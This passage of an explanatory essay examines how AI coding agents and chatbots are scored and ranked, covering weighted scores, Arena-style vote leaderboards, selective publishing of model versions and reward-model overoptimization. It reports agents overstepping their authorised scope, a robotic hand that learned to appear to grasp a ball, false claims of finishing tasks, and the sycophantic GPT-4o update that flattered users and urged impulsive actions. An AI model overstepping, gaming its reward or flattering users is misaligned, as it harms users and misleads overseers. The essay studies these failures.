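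Codex with Codex-5.1-mini had fewer safe successes and more oversteps than three of the other four configurations, so it scores below them at every weight. Those three dominate it, meaning they are at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. A dominated configuration loses under any formula that rewards successes and penalises oversteps. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 also dominates OpenCode with Haiku 4.5. Of the ten pairs of configurations, four have the same winner at every weight, and in the other six the winner depends on the weight.

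A single ranking is safe if each model dominates the one below it, or if every weight a user might reasonably choose gives the same order. Neither is true here, but the evaluator can still discard the two dominated configurations and consider only the remaining three.

One system dominates another only if its lead is larger than chance would explain. OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini had an overstep rate only 0.4 percentage points lower than Codex with the same model, a gap that could easily disappear in a rerun of the 2,208 prompts. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 has a much more reliable lead over Codex with Codex-5.1-mini, at almost six points on both measurements.

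Adding measurements also makes dominance rarer. Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode, so if asking counts as a benefit, OpenCode no longer dominates Codex for that model.

A weighted score can't express every reasonable preference, because some options never come first at any weight w even though no other option dominates them. OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini is one of these, yet it is the best choice for someone who wants as many safe successes as possible with no more than one overstep in every three runs.

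### When a score can exist at all

A score can represent an evaluator's preferences only if they are complete and transitive, the two conditions with which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* begins. Preferences are complete if the evaluator can compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. For a finite list of options, these conditions also guarantee that such a score exists.

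Completeness fails if the evaluator has no view on whether deleting a colleague's branch is worse than exposing a private key. Transitivity can fail even under a natural rule, such as preferring the agent that wins more tests. Suppose agent X beats Y on choosing targets and asking questions, Y beats Z on choosing targets and respecting limits, and Z beats X on respecting limits and asking questions. Each wins two of the three tests, so the rule prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and no set of scores can match those preferences.

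Even when outcomes can be ranked, numbers that record only their order can't be meaningfully averaged. This matters because an agent's outcomes vary from run to run, so choosing an agent means choosing between gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, one gamble has equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's. An evaluator who wants to average scores across runs needs numbers that also record how far apart the outcomes are.

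In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed the conditions under which such numbers exist. Besides completeness and transitivity, their theorem requires continuity and independence. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For a coding agent, this implies that at some chance of success the evaluator would be indifferent between letting it act and having it do nothing, and that chance determines the weight.

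Some people reject continuity because they wouldn't accept any risk of death to gain $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Similarly, a firm may say that no convenience could justify any risk to its live database while still letting its engineers work on it.

Independence means that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which is better. This implies that cutting the overstep rate by one percentage point is worth the same wherever the rate starts. Many people would value a cut from 1% to 0% more than one from 31% to 30%, because they value certainty. The economist Maurice Allais described a famous case of this kind, and the encyclopedia notes that people who choose this way don't seem irrational. An evaluator with this preference can still give each agent an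 overall score, but can't calculate it by scoring individual runs and averaging.

### Strict priorities

Someone who rejects continuity may want a strict priority, such as "never exceed the authorised scope, and subject to that, succeed as often as possible". The evaluator compares overstep rates first and uses successes only to break ties. On UnderSpecBench, this ranks Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 first and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 last. The weighted score ranks all five in the same order at any weight above about 1.55, so a strict priority can look the same as a large weight.

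The strict priority and the weighted score can rank a new agent differently. Suppose a sixth agent never succeeds but oversteps in 26.9% of runs, a tenth of a percentage point less often than Claude Code with Haiku 4.5. The strict priority ranks this agent first. For the weighted score to give the same ranking, w × 0.1 has to exceed 21.4, so the weight w must be above 214. If the gap were a hundredth of a point, the weight would have to be above 2,140. Because the gap can be arbitrarily small, no single weight matches the strict priority for every possible agent.

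If the rates can take any value, no real-valued score can represent the strict priority. At each overstep rate, an agent that sometimes succeeds must score higher than one that never does, so their two scores mark the ends of an interval. The intervals for different overstep rates can't overlap, because every agent with a lower overstep rate must outscore every agent with a higher one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as overstep rates. This is impossible, because any range of real numbers contains more numbers than there are fractions.

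This proof does not apply to a finite benchmark, because the rates can take only certain values. With 2,208 runs per agent, a weight of 2,208 always reproduces the strict priority. But with that weight, a single overstep outweighs any number of successes, even though a rerun could easily change the number of oversteps by 20.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses a strict priority by adding an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. It shows that such preferences require two numbers for each option, in effect its probability of safety and its expected reward, and that the second matters only when options tie on the first. Taken literally, this rule favours an agent that never acts, since that is the surest way to avoid overstepping.

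A related limit applies to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward at each step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, outside trivial cases, no such reward can express a strict priority or the aim of making the worst component as good as possible. The worst component's value can still serve as a score for a whole agent, but that score isn't a total of rewards for separate steps.

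### What each rule hides

Evaluators have several ways to combine measurements, and on the same five configurations those rules pick three different winners.

| Rule | First on UnderSpecBench | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, w = 0.5 | OpenCode + DeepSeek-v4 | Oversteps that successes made up for |
| Weighted score, w = 1 | Claude Code + Haiku 4.5 | The same, at a different exchange rate |
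| Worse of two rates: safe success and runs without an overstep | OpenCode + DeepSeek-v4 | Everything except the lower rate |
| Most safe successes, with oversteps in at most a third of runs | OpenCode + Codex-5.1-mini | How close each configuration came to the limit |
| Profile of all the rates | None | Nothing, but the reader has to do the weighing |

A weighted mean lets a high score offset a low one. In the earlier example, the agent that scored 90% and 60% tied at 75% with the agent that scored 70% and 80%. The stated weights can also mislead if scores vary more on some tests than on others. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that leading models score between 0.5 and 0.8 on GPQA, a difficult science test, but nearly all reach about 0.95 on HellaSwag, an easier test. If the two were averaged with equal weights, GPQA would decide almost every comparison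 between these models.

Scoring by the worst component prevents strengths from cancelling weaknesses, and ranks the second of those agents higher, 70 to 60. On UnderSpecBench, however, this seemingly cautious rule puts the configuration that oversteps most in first place. Every configuration's safe success rate is lower than its rate of runs without an overstep, so the score is always the safe success rate, and an overstep lowers it only if the run would otherwise have counted as a success. The rule is also sensitive to noise, since the lowest of several uncertain scores is often the one that random error lowered most.

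A harmonic mean penalises weak components without ignoring the rest. It gives the two agents 72.0% and 74.7%. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) uses one to rank 42 small models that handle both images and text. Switching to an ordinary mean, a geometric mean or the worst component hardly changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94 with the original. The choice of measurements mattered more for those models, since leaving out one particular measurement lowered the correlation to 0.89. The choice of formula matters more in UnderSpecBench, because the configuration with the most successes also has the most oversteps.

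People who ask for a strict priority often actually want a pass/fail gate. The evaluator sets a maximum overstep rate, removes the agents above it, and ranks the rest by success. The limit then matters as much as the weight did. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 ranks first at a limit of 30%, OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini at one third, and DeepSeek-v4 at 50%. An agent near the limit can pass or fail by chance. OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in 32.2% of runs, with a margin of error of about two points, so its true rate could be above one third.

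Safe success is itself a pass/fail gate applied to each run, so a needlessly forceful command on the right branch scores the same as wiping a live system. More gates can separate these cases, and the usual problem is that evaluators use only one or two. The economist Mandler proved that an ordered list of pass/fail criteria can represent any preference, including strict priorities, although the list may have to be very long.

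A profile avoids all these losses by reporting each measurement separately. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found models whose overall accuracy was within five percentage points of each other but whose strengths across subjects and skills were quite different. A buyer who saw only the overall figures would think the models interchangeable. But a profile doesn't determine which model to choose, and a reader faced with 20 rates may pick the one that supports a decision already made. Publishing the profile with the range of weights for which each model scores highest would make such selective use harder.

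### The case for one overall judgement

Choosing a model means deciding which one is best, even if the others are left unranked. Combining tests can make that choice more reliable. If four tests measure the same thing and each has a reliability of 0.50, their total has a reliability of 0.80, because random errors partly cancel out. If the four tests measure unrelated things, the total's reliability stays at 0.50. Evidence that the parts of faithfulness vary together would therefore strengthen the case for adding them up, though it wouldn't determine how much weight each part should get.

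Another option is to skip the parts and ask people which of two results is better overall. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with scoring by rubric, a list of specific criteria that earn or lose points. The study used 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance. The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On any one task, a lawyer either scored three documents with an expert-written rubric or compared the documents in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

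Lawyers comparing two documents preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric totals favoured it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap was much larger after the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task. Rankings from comparisons then had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rankings from rubrics. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics.

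Pooling helped the comparisons so much because random errors cancel out in a majority. Each pair of quality levels on a task had 17 comparisons on average, which would raise accuracy from 67% to about 93% if the judges are independent. Pooling can't fix a rubric whose criteria fail to separate the levels. On individual criteria, documents from different levels earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. Other rubrics might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

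Much of the advantage of comparisons was associated with document length. The document from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers then had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons, with the weaker document replaced by a version longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance, and the lawyers would choose the excellent document about 57% of the time at equal length. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the figures come from different samples and length may have helped the rubric totals too.

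Longer documents may also contain more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. It does show that people making an overall judgement apply weights without stating them, and it took a separate experiment to find out how much length counted. With a rubric, readers can at least see which criteria decided the result.

The main experiment also avoided trade-offs, because the instructions for each higher level asked for a document that was better in all six respects. In effect, it tested whether people can recognise when one document is better than another in every respect. Yang and colleagues also tested 1,500 pairs of documents with mixed strengths, and comparisons still beat rubrics, by 58% to 45%. But GPT-5.4 judged these pairs, with no lawyers involved, and the researchers decided which document was better by weighting all six respects equally. An evaluator weighing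 successes against oversteps has no such agreed answer to check a judge against.

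## How leaderboards combine people who want different things

If an evaluator asks people which of two answers is better overall, the evaluator doesn't have to choose weights, because each person applies their own. But the evaluator then has to combine different people's judgments. The best-known example is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and went by LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena turns these votes into one score per model.

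The voters judge responses to requests they wrote themselves, which doesn't happen in most benchmarks. But they want different things, so it isn't obvious what a single score means.

### From votes to a rating

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each system one strength, θ. The difference between two strengths predicts the vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

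This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of a test item. The analyst picks the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the predicted vote doesn't depend on who is voting.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

lead of A over B = 400 × log₁₀(A's share of the votes / B's share)

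Model A should win 53% of the votes if it leads by 20 points, 64% if it leads by 100, and 91% if it leads by 400.

Suppose agent A deletes old branches straight away, agent B shows the user the list first, and A gets 60% of the votes. A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. Every user might lean slightly towards A and pick it 60% of the time, or 60% of users might always pick A while 40% always pick B. The lead is the same in both cases, however many people vote. Giving everyone A does little harm in the first case, but in the second it gives 40% of users the agent they always like less.

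Repeated votes by the same people would show whether a 60–40 split comes from individuals who each lean 60 to 40 or from two camps with fixed preferences. Someone who leans 60 to 40 and compares A with B twice will give the same answer both times with 52% probability (0.6² + 0.4²), while a member of a fixed camp will always give the same answer. A leaderboard that pools votes without tracking who cast them discards this evidence.

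Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one user ranks three systems A-B-C, another B-C-A and another C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each system wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, when the real split is always two to one. A tie is fair overall, since the three systems are in identical positions, but it would mislead a buyer choosing only between A and B.

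### The voting rule inside the formula

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people differ in ways that the data don't record, the Bradley–Terry model ranks systems in the same order as their Borda counts, provided all pairs are equally likely to be compared. A system's Borda count is its average share of the votes against the other systems. In elections, the equivalent rule gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks them.

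The best-fitting strengths make each system's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so among systems that face the same opponents equally often, the one with more wins gets the higher strength. Arena doesn't sample all pairs equally, but it reweights the votes to compensate, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

Borda counts can behave strangely. Suppose 60% of users rank three systems A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A.

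| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

With only A and B on the leaderboard, A leads by 70 points. Once C joins, B leads by about 53 points, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B's developer could therefore gain by entering C, a system that everybody likes less than B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head to head.

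B's win is defensible, because 40% of users rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Someone who has to pick one system for everybody might well prefer B. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) advocates a different rule, which picks a system at random, with the probabilities set so that no rival would win more than half the votes against it on average. That rule would pick A here, and would give each system in the cycle a one-in-three chance.

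Votes also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Leaving it out saves the majority a small inconvenience, but the students who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college. Similarly, the agent that shows its list before deleting would trail by about 240 points if 80% of users found the check a slight nuisance, even if the other 20% would lose work without it.

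The Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the differences between people are random noise that affects every system alike. The two rankings can differ when one group needs a particular behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method of learning from comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average benefit, so leaderboard designers who want to account for strong needs have to ask people about them.

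### Who votes, and on what

Arena's overall ranking reflects the requests its visitors happen to type. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?*. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI. Over 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them. Another 205 were questions about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

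The researchers sorted the prompts into 53 mid-level categories and compared the ranking in each with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance and two other categories, but it was 0.60 for data processing and 0.70 for web page design and programming. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics. Some of this variation must be noise, since each category contains far fewer votes than the whole dataset, but MiniMax's record of 138 wins and 30 losses in mathematics is too lopsided to be noise.

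Even voters who wrote the question sometimes misjudge the answers. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to 2,143 math questions. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters who picked a winner chose the right one only 74% of the time.

HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by the research-recruitment company Prolific, addresses who votes. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person chose a topic, held the same conversation of at least three turns with two of 28 models, and then compared them. The analysis extends Bradley–Terry to allow for ties and adds an adjustment for each group. It then weights the groups to match the census.

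Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so small shifts in rank mean little. But the groups were of similar size, so noise should affect them about equally, and the larger shifts by age are probably real.

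Gemini 2.5 Pro still came out on top, with a 95.6% probability of being the best overall, and it also ranked first among older users in both countries. Weighting the groups by the census makes the average more representative, but the result is still an average, so Prolific's *Leaderboards* also lets visitors compare models across the 22 groups.

HUMAINE's results also suggest that general preference votes barely measure whether a model respects limits. Participants declared a tie in 10% of overall verdicts but in 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. A model has few opportunities to overstep in an ordinary conversation about sport or cooking.

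### Adjusting for style and splitting by category

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena, responded with style control, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to account for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. According to Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models with this adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

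Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 Arena began including votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These voters favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

These terms remove only the average taste, so differences in taste remain. If half of users want longer answers and half want shorter ones, the estimated effect of length is about zero and the adjustment does almost nothing. The adjustment may also remove credit for something a user asked for, such as a table or a full explanation.

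Visitors to Arena see the "Overall" ranking by default, but they can switch to a ranking based on expert prompts or on prompts from a particular occupation. The site also shows the range of ranks that a model could plausibly hold. In February 2026 Arena launched Max, a service that uses past votes to predict which model will handle each prompt best and sends the prompt to that model. Categories and routing help when different requests suit different models, but not when two people enter the same prompt and want different things.

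### Making room for large minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of every head-to-head result can fail to reveal that users are split into opposing camps. In their example, 60% of users rank six systems a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% rank them in reverse. They construct a second population with much more mixed rankings, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every pair of systems gets the same split of votes in both populations, so Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking, from a to f. If users try the top three, everyone in the mixed population will find their favourite, but 40% of the divided population will try the three systems they like least.

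To prevent this, the paper borrows a condition called local stability from the theory of committee elections. For every k, no more than 1/k of users may prefer any one system outside the top k to all of the top k. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to each of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the ranking fails at k = 3. Moving f up to third place fixes this failure.

The proposed method builds a set of k systems in rounds. Each round adds a few systems that suit many of the users whom earlier choices served badly, then sets the newly satisfied users aside. Repeating this for larger values of k produces a full ranking. The number of comparisons each user has to make is roughly proportional to k, and the platform has to choose those comparisons as it goes. The researchers therefore couldn't run their method on Arena's existing votes.

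The mathematical guarantee is weak at the top of a leaderboard, where most people look. For a single set of k systems, it caps the share of users who prefer some excluded system at about 16/k. For a full ranking, the cap is four times as high. For a top ten, even the single-set cap is about 160%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The method did much better in simulations, where it met the stricter 1/k condition at every cutoff.

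For those simulations, Haghtalab and colleagues created artificial users from Arena's votes on 20 leading models, with one cluster for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a cluster mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated the condition at the top four and top five. With moderate disagreement it violated the condition only at the top five, and with a lot of disagreement it did so at no cutoff. The problem is therefore real but limited in data like Arena's, at least if prompt categories are a fair substitute for groups of people. Using prompt categories may understate the problem, because one person can ask about both code and poetry, and two people with the same job can disagree about how much initiative an agent should take.

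Local stability also lets any system rank first, because at k = 1 the limit is 100% of users. The method helps people who will try several systems, but not those whose employer picks one for everyone.

### Choosing which entries to publish

A leaderboard's scores also depend on which results developers reveal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let companies test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 versions and Meta tested 27, shortly before releasing Llama 4.

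The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the noise by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069 with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected error. But errors of this size still inflate the result when only the highest score is chosen. Each copy had a margin of error of about 21 points. With margins like that, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average, enough to make an even match look like a 53 to 47 split.

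The size of the effect on Arena is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates an effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

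New votes remove the luck, but not the advantage a company gets from picking the version voters like best. Arena says that helping companies find their best models is good, and it is, provided the voters want what the models' eventual users want. The Llama 4 entry shows how much the two groups' preferences can differ. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference.

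Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still allows companies to test several private versions of a model. It now labels the released model's score as preliminary until enough votes come in after release, which is a reasonable way to correct for lucky scores. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish the score of every version tested.

### Whether one ranking is good enough

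The evidence partly supports the argument that a single ranking predicts most users' choices well enough. HUMAINE had a clear overall winner despite the differences between age groups, and several of Arena's categories rank models almost exactly as the overall list does. When two models are 400 points apart, nine voters in ten should agree about which is better, and a buyer can safely rule out the weaker one without knowing much about the voters.

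The argument is much weaker near the top of the leaderboard, where buyers usually make their choice. A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win only 53% of votes, and a difference in age or type of work could easily reverse that result. Even with a 100-point lead, it would lose 36% of votes.

How much this harms people outside the majority depends on whether they can choose for themselves. A programmer who dislikes the top-ranked agent can switch to another in an afternoon, unless their firm has standardised on it, but switching won't help if developers train every model on the same pooled votes. A model can also be accurate overall and still do such harm. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an invented example with two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A language model that swaps the two groups'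 views gets both badly wrong but still matches the overall figure of 50%.

The majority's preference is often irrelevant to whether an agent is faithful to a particular user's intent. Even if 60% of voters like an agent that deletes branches without asking, it doesn't have permission to delete those of a programmer in the other 40%.

### Letting users set the weights

Jung and colleagues propose letting users decide what counts in a ranking. They built an interface that lets people select categories of prompts, double the weight of some, read examples and watch the ranking change. Ten people with experience of AI, including engineers, a security consultant and a university lecturer, used it to choose one of ten models for a particular job. One participant who had thought Claude Opus was the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on the categories they needed. Another ignored a model's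 100% win rate in a maths teaching category because it was based on so few votes.

Small vote counts are a general problem across categories. The interface offers 400 narrow categories, with an average of about 13 votes per model in each. A win rate based on 13 votes has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. The 53 broader categories average about 97 votes per model, which gives a margin of about ten points, still too wide to separate closely matched models. Users can combine categories to get more votes, but then the ranking fits their needs less closely.

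Choosing categories also changes the mix of prompts without changing whose opinions count. A lawyer who counts only legal prompts gets the average preference of everyone who typed one, including people who wanted a quick answer about a parking fine. Ideally the lawyer could weight voters too, for example by counting only those who agreed with the lawyer on a dozen sample comparisons. That would require more votes from each person and a record of who cast them.

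The researchers acknowledge that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims, incomplete understanding or their organisation's biases. Recording the weights before seeing the ranking would at least stop people from adjusting them until a favourite wins. Users also need a sensible default, because many won't know which categories matter to them. The study was too small and short to show whether people who set their own weights end up with models that serve them better.

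For faithfulness, letting users weight measured failures would be more useful than letting them weight categories of votes. Arena has started to collect the necessary data. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks agents partly by what happens in real sessions, such as how often users express disapproval or have to retry. In October it added an Alignment Index that covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

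These measures need as much care as votes do. Until September, Arena's steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. But separate rates for unauthorised actions and completed tasks would let each user decide how to weight them, instead of accepting the voters' mix of preferences.

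## What happens when models are selected and trained on the number

A leaderboard ranks existing models. Developers also use scores to choose which version of a model to release, and in training they reward the model for whatever raises the score. A score that tracks faithfulness well across existing models can stop tracking it when it is used in these ways, because the quickest way to raise a total is usually to work on the component that is easiest to improve.

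Suppose a score is the plain average of two rates: how often an agent meets the explicit requirements of a request, and how often it respects the limits the user took for granted. The user cares four times as much about the limits. These figures are invented:

| | Requirements met | Limits respected | Score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 |
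| Model C | 70% | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| C after a round of training on requirements | 80% | 66% | 73 | 68.8 |
| C after two such rounds | 90% | 62% | 76 | 67.6 |
| C after a round of training on limits | 70% | 74% | 72 | 73.2 |

The score can favor the wrong training, even though comparing A, B and C would suggest that it measures exactly what the user values. Explicit requirements are easy to check and therefore easy to train. A round of training on them adds ten points on requirements, but it also makes the agent prioritize finishing more, which lowers its result on limits by four points. The overall score is then 73. A round of training on limits adds only four points on limits, for an overall score of 72. A developer who follows the score will therefore train on requirements and will be pleased with the second round too, although the user is worse off after each one.

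Giving limits four times the weight would fix this example, but only because the score already includes limits. Changing the weights can't protect a behaviour that isn't measured.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between responses and then gives any new response a single score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a system optimizes that score too hard. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which the researchers treated as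 the true one, rose at first and then fell.

One of the two methods they studied was best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α is the initial rate of gain, and β is how quickly the reward model goes wrong. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, picking the best of 16 answers would gain 0.99, the best of about 1,400 would gain the maximum of 1.25, and the best of 60,000 would gain only 1.16. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced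 a similar rise and fall.

Random error explains part of the disappointment. If 40% of the variation in a score is noise, a version that scores ten points above average is typically only six points better than average. But this simple kind of noise can't explain the fall, because a higher score would still mean a better version on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

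*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, further optimization adds risk without extra benefit. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

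Gao's and Aouad's teams both used a reward model in place of people, so its choices were right by definition. Real labels can differ from what people intended. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. This second gap, between labels and intent, could easily be the larger one for faithfulness, because outsiders often misjudge what a user wanted and users often don't know what an agent did.

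### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves.

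The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably increased the sycophancy further.

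Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy. It released the model on the strength of the good figures, despite the unease of a few experts.

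The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also acknowledges that no single default can suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

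Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase, a choice of default personalities, and more emphasis on users' long-term satisfaction.

Critics of single numbers can fairly cite this training as evidence. Adding a signal from user ratings to the combined reward apparently weakened another signal, and OpenAI didn't notice because each change had looked good separately. Although users are usually the best judges of what they meant, a thumbs-up mostly records whether an answer pleased them at that moment, and people can be pleased by an answer they would reject on reflection. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that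 removed the new signal to see whether the sycophancy went away.

The release decision is weaker evidence against single numbers, because OpenAI relied on a range of evaluations, safety checks, A/B results and expert opinions. Publishing all of them side by side would have revealed nothing specific about sycophancy, whereas a single score that gave enough weight to a sycophancy test might have stopped the launch. The more obvious faults were the lack of such a test and the decision to let average approval outweigh a warning. Allowing behaviour problems to block a launch addresses the second fault, but OpenAI would still need the right test. Flattery and agreement with false claims can vary separately, so a test of flattery alone could pass a model that endorses whatever the user believes.

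### Whether a scalar reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) had already proposed, in more general terms, that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce intelligence and its associated abilities. In their example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them, and enough social skill to mislead thieves about where the nuts are. They added that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they regarded learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions usually don't generalise.

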